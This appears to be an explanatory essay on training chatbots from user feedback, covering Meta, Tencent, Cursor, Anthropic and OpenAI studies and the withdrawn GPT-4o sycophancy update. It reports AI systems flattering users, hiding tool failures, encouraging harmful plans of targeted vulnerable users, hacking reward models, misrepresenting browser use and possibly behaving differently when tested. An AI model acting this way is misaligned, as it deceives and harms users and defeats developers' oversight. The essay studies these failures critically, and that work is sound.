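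Cursor uses nearly the same mechanism in Composer 2.5, but the feedback doesn't come from users. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools into the agent's context at that point, then trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint. This keeps the detail of written feedback, but Cursor has to know in advance which behaviour it wants to correct.

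### Code that stays in the file

Cursor's results are more convincing than Meta's, probably largely because of the signals they trained on. A user risks nothing by giving a heart and can give one before trying the advice, but someone who keeps broken code has to deal with the consequences. Approval also depends partly on tone, as the exclamation marks in Meta's experiment suggest, while tone doesn't affect whether code runs.

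*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method built on this idea at the Chinese company Tencent. The paper argues that professional programmers will correct a bad suggestion until the code works, because they are responsible for the result. When a programmer's editor requests a completion, the system records the text just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two points, whether the programmer or the model writes it, until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. The code between the two points at that moment becomes the example of what the model should have suggested.

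The code needs some cleaning. A programmer may have written several functions before moving on, so a language model cuts the example down to the piece the programmer needed at the time. A separate check removes broken syntax, passwords and malicious patterns. Some examples are deliberately empty, to teach the model being trained when to suggest nothing, but too many of them made it suggest too little.

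Over five months, while the team kept improving this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one, which suggests that the model had learned more than one company's habits. Unfortunately, the main measure is acceptance, even though the argument for the method is that what programmers eventually keep is more informative than what they accept.

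Because Echo trains on examples instead of a reward, the model has no score to inflate, and the programmer's corrections become part of the training target. But the model can still influence its own training data, because a suggestion that a programmer accepts without reading properly becomes an example to imitate. Dong and colleagues also admit that the code programmers keep may be a quick fix they intend to replace. Kept code is evidence only that it was good enough for the moment, though this is still stronger evidence than a heart reaction.

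It's unclear how widely this approach will work. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect agents to work for longer on their own. Users would then react less often but judge a complete piece of work. On a project that lasts weeks, it would also be harder to trace the outcome to any one decision. Most chatbot conversations don't produce anything like a code file. Someone who asks how to handle an argument with their sister may get excellent or terrible advice, and the log usually ends before it's clear which.

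Even coding companies do much of their training without users' reactions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. Cursor also developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. According to Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*, Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code, but its reinforcement learning used difficult problems in realistic environments. For the latest Copilot model, Microsoft's teams based the reward on a language model's pass-or-fail judgment of each suggestion, and used programmers' reactions in A/B tests.

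## The case for using user data as evidence, not as the reward

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken much the same approach with some of their chatbots as Microsoft did with Copilot. They use live data to learn what people ask and where a model fails, and rely on trained annotators or written principles to determine what counts as a good answer.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that its correct answer is wrong, the chatbot gives in, and the user thanks it. Training on the user's reaction would reward the chatbot for giving in. The developer could instead treat the conversation as evidence that the chatbot gives in under pressure, and have someone else judge whether it should have. The judging takes extra work, but it keeps a correct answer from being scored as bad because it annoyed the user.

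### Meta's character chatbots

Meta has published the most detailed account of this approach. Nie and colleagues describe CharacterFlywheel, a cycle of data collection, training and testing that produced 15 versions of the company's character chatbots between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024. After launch, the team repeated the cycle with fresh live conversations and ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version.

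Annotators saw a character's description and a conversation, and ranked two replies by how engaging they were. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. In separate sessions, they mildly provoked the characters to test whether the characters would stay in role. The team filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count, so that the reward model trained on them wouldn't simply favor long replies or ones with many emoji. This model, which had 70 billion parameters, supplied the main part of the reward.

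The team also trained models on live data to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, leave a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. User signals stayed noisy even after a lot of filtering, whereas the team could control what went into the annotators' data. The predictors for continuing and for thumbs-up were the most reliable, and they mostly agreed with the main reward model about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made even these predictors unfit as a direct reward:

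- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and then press thumbs-up on the concrete answer that follows it. The predictor therefore favours wordy answers over clarifying questions, even when the question is what made the answer good.
- **Ratings at the end.** Because thumbs-up cluster around goodbyes, the predictor favours flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.
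- **Uneven ratios.** The predictor can do well just by recognising the types of conversation that draw more positive reactions.
- **Earlier mood.** The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed. Someone who has enjoyed ten replies may well press thumbs-up on a mediocre eleventh.

Delayed feedback and end-of-conversation ratings are probably the more dangerous sources of bias, because they push the chatbot towards particular behaviour. The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for every reply to a given prompt, so they mostly make the predictor bad at telling those replies apart.

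The team ended up using predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores in rejection sampling. The team also used live data to choose prompts. Picking the prompts with the lowest average scores brought in four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, because the reward model tended to give long conversations lower scores. The team instead picked prompts where the scores of the chatbot's replies varied most.

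### The failure of version 12

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people used the chatbots, and depth is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

The reward model, by contrast, had scored version 12 highly on user traffic. Its win rate is the share of prompts on which it scores the new version's reply above the old version's, so 50% means no improvement. Successful versions had typically had win rates between 50% and 65% on user traffic. Version 12's was 70.7%, but it was only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from people testing the chatbots for Meta. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, so its high scores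 were weak evidence of improvement. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it.

The team now keeps the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, though elsewhere the paper puts the ceiling at 70%. The team also treats a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the limit is based on one bad version out of eight public releases, so the exact number is best treated as a rule of thumb.

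Annotators' choices supplied the main reward for Version 12, and the chatbot still learned to exploit it, which suggests that using annotators doesn't solve the problem. User data was useful as evidence, because the A/B test showed that the higher scores hadn't produced more engagement.

Training on live prompts can also teach a chatbot bad habits even when the reward doesn't encourage them. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

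A larger problem is that Meta's goal was still engagement. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they seemed, which is another proxy for the same goal. The chatbots did improve in ways users would presumably welcome. For example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But moving the judgement from users to annotators doesn't protect users if annotators are told to find whatever keeps people talking.

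### Searching conversations for failures

Developers can also learn from conversations in which the user gave no feedback. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built for this. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task, and leaves out private details. The tool converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the summaries, and a language model gives each group a title. Analysts can browse from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones without reading the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

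Clio was good at exposing mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers' results. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Someone writing tests by hand probably wouldn't have thought to include Dungeons & Dragons. However, this method treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't find mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

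Users' reactions can also help find misbehavior. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used OpenAI's reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

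Sheahan states explicitly that the user's mood is not a training target, and one case shows why. In that case, a user grew anxious while ChatGPT was helping them try to make a girl they liked cry. Training on the user's mood might have taught ChatGPT to offer better tactics. The reasoning model flagged the plan itself as the problem, because the Model Spec bars models from engaging in negativity towards individuals. Still, a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery.

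OpenAI has also searched for distress directly. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts the 0.07% at 560,000 people.

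The estimates are rough because the signs are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages. It would flag about 1,090 messages, only 90 of them correctly. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many people.

Someone also has to decide what these searches should look for. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were at the time looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Such conversations were already in the logs, but OpenAI didn't see how common they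 were.

### Turning a failure into a test or a training example

Once a developer finds a failure, somebody has to decide what the model should have done. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and had outside experts review them. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider work by writing ideal answers or rating the models' answers. OpenAI then trained its model to follow the guides and measured it again.

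*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI also made permanent tests out of cases its existing models had handled badly. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health set and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance set. These gains exaggerate the improvement, because a model will score low on a test made of its own known failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers, which is still a big improvement.

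Meta's chatbots often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, so the team built training data from those conversations. It also collected extra pairs of replies from annotators, because the reward model scored English replies higher. On a hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) follows one failure through the whole process. In a million conversations, the company found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth or the user's interests, in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back more often when discussing relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

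Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations that reproduced the ways people push back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should behave, called its constitution. So Anthropic used users' arguments to find where Claude tended to give in, but didn't let users decide whether it should.

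Anthropic tested the result on real conversations, submitted by users through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. The new models continued these conversations from partway through, as if the earlier replies were their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of this drop came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude models also did much of the grading, so they may share some blind spots with the models they graded.

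Written principles don't remove the pressure to please users either. In a similar test in December 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of older conversations, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus. That may have been the right choice, but it gave up some frankness for users' comfort.

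### Replaying conversations to a new model

Developers can also use old conversations to find failures in a model they haven't released yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps the conversation up to that point, and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the rates as forecasts. After the release, it applies the same checks to real traffic to see whether the forecasts were right.

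Models can't easily recognise these production evaluations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of those from ordinary tests. Production evaluations should therefore be more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) are useful but uneven. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts got it right in 7. The forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

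The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, or about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the replay and the real product, which OpenAI can probably fix. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

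Williams and colleagues also excluded from the replays users who had opted out of model improvement, business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Researchers outside the company can replay public WildChat conversations instead, but the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI suggests that chats people volunteered to share probably underrepresent sensitive uses.

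Rare failures are even harder to detect. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, replaying a million of them has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Clio has a similar weakness, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and would miss a single extreme case.

A developer can estimate the chance that the next conversation will contain a new type of failure. The classic method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If 10,000 conversations contain 20 such types, the chance is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that gives an upper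 limit on this chance and stays valid however often the developer checks it. A developer can therefore keep testing until the limit is low enough. But the limit doesn't measure how bad a new failure would be.

### What annotators miss

Supporters of direct optimisation reasonably reply that annotators are expensive and not obviously better judges. Annotators' judgements also become outdated. When Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on later batches of interactive conversations, the models predicted annotators' choices only 50–55% of the time, close to chance.

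Annotators also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three people judge the same pairs of replies. Training a reward model on these judgements raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when tested on one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Even OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another about mental health answers only 71–77% of the time.

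Annotators can be swayed by flattery too. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, from 2023, analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. A match with the user's existing beliefs strongly predicted which answer people preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. A company that trained on annotators' preferences instead of user feedback could therefore still produce a sycophantic chatbot.

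The most serious objection remains that annotators usually can't see whether an answer worked. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data, but an annotator might have thought the code was fine, since it followed one reasonable reading of the request.

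This is a strong argument for looking at what users do next, but not for making their reactions the reward. The reasoning model in Sheahan's study read the user's complaint and then judged the answer against the Model Spec, under which models should ask for clarification when a request is unclear. An annotator could do the same if the developer showed them the rest of the conversation. But neither could have done this if the user had closed the window without replying.

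## The case that rewarding user approval teaches manipulation

Some researchers think that approval is the wrong thing to reward, however carefully a developer cleans the data. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns reward more common. A chatbot can earn a user's approval by helping, but also by influencing the user's judgement, for instance by hiding a mistake or praising a bad plan. Training will tend to produce influence where it is easier than helping. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as some answers happen to flatter users more than others and get better ratings.

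Feedback is gameable if a model can make it more positive by harmful means such as deception. Some user feedback is likely to be gameable because people like being agreed with, often rate an answer before they see its consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does for them. A few users also reward bad behaviour on purpose. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, adds that a model rewarded for affirming people can learn to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing.

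The general logic is hard to dispute, and Composer's needless clarifying questions were a mild example of it. It is less clear how often influencing users is the easier way to get their approval, especially for a model that has already had safety training.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. The method scores answers the same way direct preference optimisation does. Training raises the scores of good answers and lowers those of bad ones, with smaller adjustments once an answer's score is far from a reference point.

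In each round, the chatbot typically held 160 new conversations per environment, while a second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The ten highest-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those 20, then repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

The researchers built four environments. In "therapy-talk", users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to give it. One user, a pharmacist who gambled, was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In "political-questions", the chatbot already tended to agree with users, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

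In "booking-assistance", the chatbot used a booking tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to cast doubt on the trip. In "action-advice", users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

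The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, which is surprisingly fast for a method that can only reinforce answers the model happens to produce.

### Why a few vulnerable users are enough

Most people seeking help with an addiction presumably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while treating everyone else properly.

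Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 from everyone, while flattery earns 0.9 from the vulnerable 2% and 0.3 from the rest. The average rewards are

- honesty for everyone: 0.600
- flattery for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312
- flattery for the vulnerable only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606

Targeting produces the higher average, but only by 0.006. A developer watching the average would see a 1% improvement and no sign of a problem. If the vulnerable group were smaller, the gain would shrink but never become a loss.

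However, the model has to tell which users are vulnerable. If a user has a probability q of being vulnerable, flattery earns 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 0.6 only when q is above 0.5. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue raises q above 0.5 only if it is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others.

Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot a strong clue about which users were vulnerable. It could read notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests, the chatbot also learned to target users based on how they wrote or on a preference for red over blue. When the opening messages contained no clues, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. But half the users in these follow-ups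 were vulnerable, so much weaker clues would be enough. The results don't show that a chatbot could identify vulnerable users from subtle hints if they made up only 2% of users.

### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filtering, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, it led to a subtler problem in which the chatbot no longer lied about bookings but talked users out of making them. For example, it told one user who wanted film festival tickets that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring.

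The filter missed many cases like this, even though the failed booking was in its input and its instructions classed hiding errors as deceptive. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, because the incentive remains after each fix, so the manipulation returns in a form that is harder to detect.

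Standard tests barely detected the change. The sycophancy tests checked, for example, whether the chatbot changed a quiz answer when the user suggested a wrong one, or praised a poem more when the user said they liked it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completed unfinished sentences. Scores often stayed the same even when all users were vulnerable, and they matched the original model's when 2% were. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harm in therapy-talk.

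This makes sense, because the tests didn't include any gullible gamblers, and a reply can cheerfully support stealing without using toxic language. Language models could spot the blatant cases when they judged the chatbot's replies to users like those in training. A developer could run that check, but an outsider using public tests would probably miss the problem.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped much either. When the researchers asked it to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, but the chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 answers.

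### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained models to compete for approval from simulated customers, voters and social media users. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote competing versions of sales pitches, campaign statements and posts. Twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between the versions, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

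The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were often low, and the sales and election figures combine results from different training runs. The table below pairs each gain with the harm from the same run, using the method that included comments.

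| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08% → 6.41%; populism: 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66% → 4.79%; harmful encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.78% → 5.53%; harmful encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% |

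The sales result is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but Llama's fell. El and Zou repeated the experiments with audiences described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation still rose by 18–19% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. So competing for approval often made the models behave worse, though less consistently than the abstract suggests.

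In one part of the study, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that simulated approval can predict real approval, but not that false claims caused the preference. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

### Newer experiments

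The closest replication makes the original result look less universal. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of the original environments. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited them less in therapy-talk (the correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72).

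The difference seems to come from how the model could tell that a user was vulnerable. In therapy-talk, the prompt told the model that it was a therapist and that the user was vulnerable, and larger models mostly responded with caution. In action-advice, vulnerability showed only in how eagerly the user sought validation, and larger models were better at detecting this. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did badly in therapy-talk, so the protection there came from safety training, not size alone.

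The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to each prompt, so training could reinforce only behaviour the model produced fairly often. The original study picked the ten best of 160 conversations, which lets a rare harmful answer into the training data if it scores well.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small Qwen models directly for influence. The models played prosecutors in historical trials and were rewarded for raising a simulated juror's belief in conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Penalising dishonest and coercive tactics more than halved their use, which is more encouraging than the filtering results, but it also made the models' gains in persuasiveness much smaller. The study shows what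 can happen when influence is rewarded, but not how often training on user approval rewards it.

Other results are weaker or point the other way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training agents to favour a business's interests raised their deception rate only from 21% to 23–25%, although the training runs were small. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of simulated users gave biased feedback. That share is far more than 2%, but the study measured general dishonesty, and a model can target a few users without becoming less honest overall. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preference data mostly rewards agreement when agreement is appropriate, which weakens the broad claim that human feedback teaches flattery. Of the effects it measured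 in deployed assistants, the largest increase in sycophancy came from giving the model a user's profile or past conversations, which is also the kind of information a model would need to target users.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

One objection is that Williams and colleagues built the result into their simulation. For example, they instructed the simulator that a vulnerable user who overspends would like the chatbot to affirm the decision. They reply that they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how common it is, and that the 2% result matters as long as a few real users give feedback like this. That is reasonable, and in a product with 100 million users, 2% would be two million people. But real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also much rarer and noisier than those from a simulator that rates every conversation, so a real model might have more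 trouble learning which users to flatter.

Another objection is that Llama-3-8B is small. The researchers got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable, and Eshuijs and colleagues' results suggest that greater capability could help or hurt, depending on the situation.

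The lack of real users is harder to answer. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such models would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators. They argue that users should be easier to game than annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companion apps known to optimise user feedback, including Chai's. These cases are only suggestive, since companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

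*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested whether models could manipulate real participants in the US, UK and India, but it didn't measure how training on people's approval changes models. Meta's experiment with hearts comes closer to doing so, because the reactions came from real users. It produced extra goodbyes and a warmer tone, but the reported scores were averages, which could easily hide harm to a small group.

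### Where the three positions disagree

Some of the disagreement about user feedback is about values, but much of it comes down to questions that evidence could settle:

- Do ratings and replies show whether an answer was good, or mostly whether it was pleasant? Direct optimisation needs at least some signals that track quality, as kept code seems to.
- Can developers correct for the fact that logs contain only the answers an earlier model gave, and reactions only from people who chose to react?
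- Does heavier use of a chatbot mean that people benefit more from it?
- Are satisfied users still better off weeks or months later? If they are, rewarding approval is much easier to defend.
- How many users give gameable feedback, and can a model identify them? The case for expecting targeted manipulation depends heavily on this.
- Does a chatbot change its users' beliefs and preferences, and then learn from the changed users?
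- How many hostile users would it take to corrupt a model that learns from the public?
- Can release tests catch a model that behaves badly with only a few people? Supporters of direct optimisation need them to, but so does a developer who only uses reactions to choose between versions.
- Do users understand that their conversations may become training data, and would they agree if they did?

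## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o. By Monday it was withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a more serious case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

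OpenAI explained the episode in a short post on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Employees later gave journalists their own account, often anonymously. It matches OpenAI's on the main events, but the employees describe clearer warnings before the release and put more of the blame on user feedback.

### Training on users' choices before April

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before the April update. People involved in the training told *The Wall Street Journal* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on the users' choices. Staff called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to a passage of the story quoted on the blog ziyunli. According to a later *Journal* story, reprinted by To Vima, the answers in each pair differed only slightly. If two answers have nearly the same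 content, tone may well decide which one the user picks.

The results were popular. Someone who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). But the versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals barely improved on its internal tests of science and reasoning. They may still have become more useful, since a chatbot can get better at planning a holiday without getting better at physics. The small gains mean that users were rewarding something those tests didn't measure, perhaps clearer explanations, warmth or flattery.

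Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was doing so well with users.

### What went into the April update

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. It says the April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The main change in how it used feedback was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

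It isn't clear how new the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first post, describes these ratings as one of the signals the company uses to teach models to apply the Model Spec, so OpenAI may have used them in some other way before making them a separate reward.

In its second post, OpenAI says that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

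An added reward can have this effect even if the main reward doesn't change at all. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and the model could answer honestly or with flattery. The main reward scores the honest answer 0.2 higher, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the main reward has weight m and the thumbs reward has weight t, the honest answer leads by

0.2m − 0.3t

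which becomes negative once t is more than two thirds of m. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI published no weights. At the tipping point, the main reward still has 60% of the total weight, so a developer could reasonably think of it as the dominant signal while the model was learning to flatter.

A small lead can also change behaviour a lot. With the usual measure of distance from the starting model (the KL divergence), fully optimising the reward multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

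exp(flattery's lead / β)

Suppose m = 1, β = 0.02, and the starting model flatters 10% of the time. If t = 0.5, honest replies score 0.05 higher than flattering ones, and training reduces flattery to about 1%. If t = 0.8, flattering replies score 0.04 higher, and training raises flattery to about 45%. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a moderate change to one weight could still make occasional flattery frequent.

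The same arithmetic shows how changes that look fine individually could cause a failure when combined. With t = 0.5, adding only the thumbs reward leaves honesty ahead by 0.05. Suppose another change, such as new prompts on which the main reward separates flattery from honesty less well, cuts the main reward's margin in favour of honesty from 0.2 to 0.14. With that change alone, honesty still leads by 0.14. With both changes, its lead is 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01, so flattery gets the higher reward. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which says that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

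### How the update passed review

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the April update using slightly different recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on its intelligence and safety evaluations.

No test in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning people could easily pass them. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test was surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

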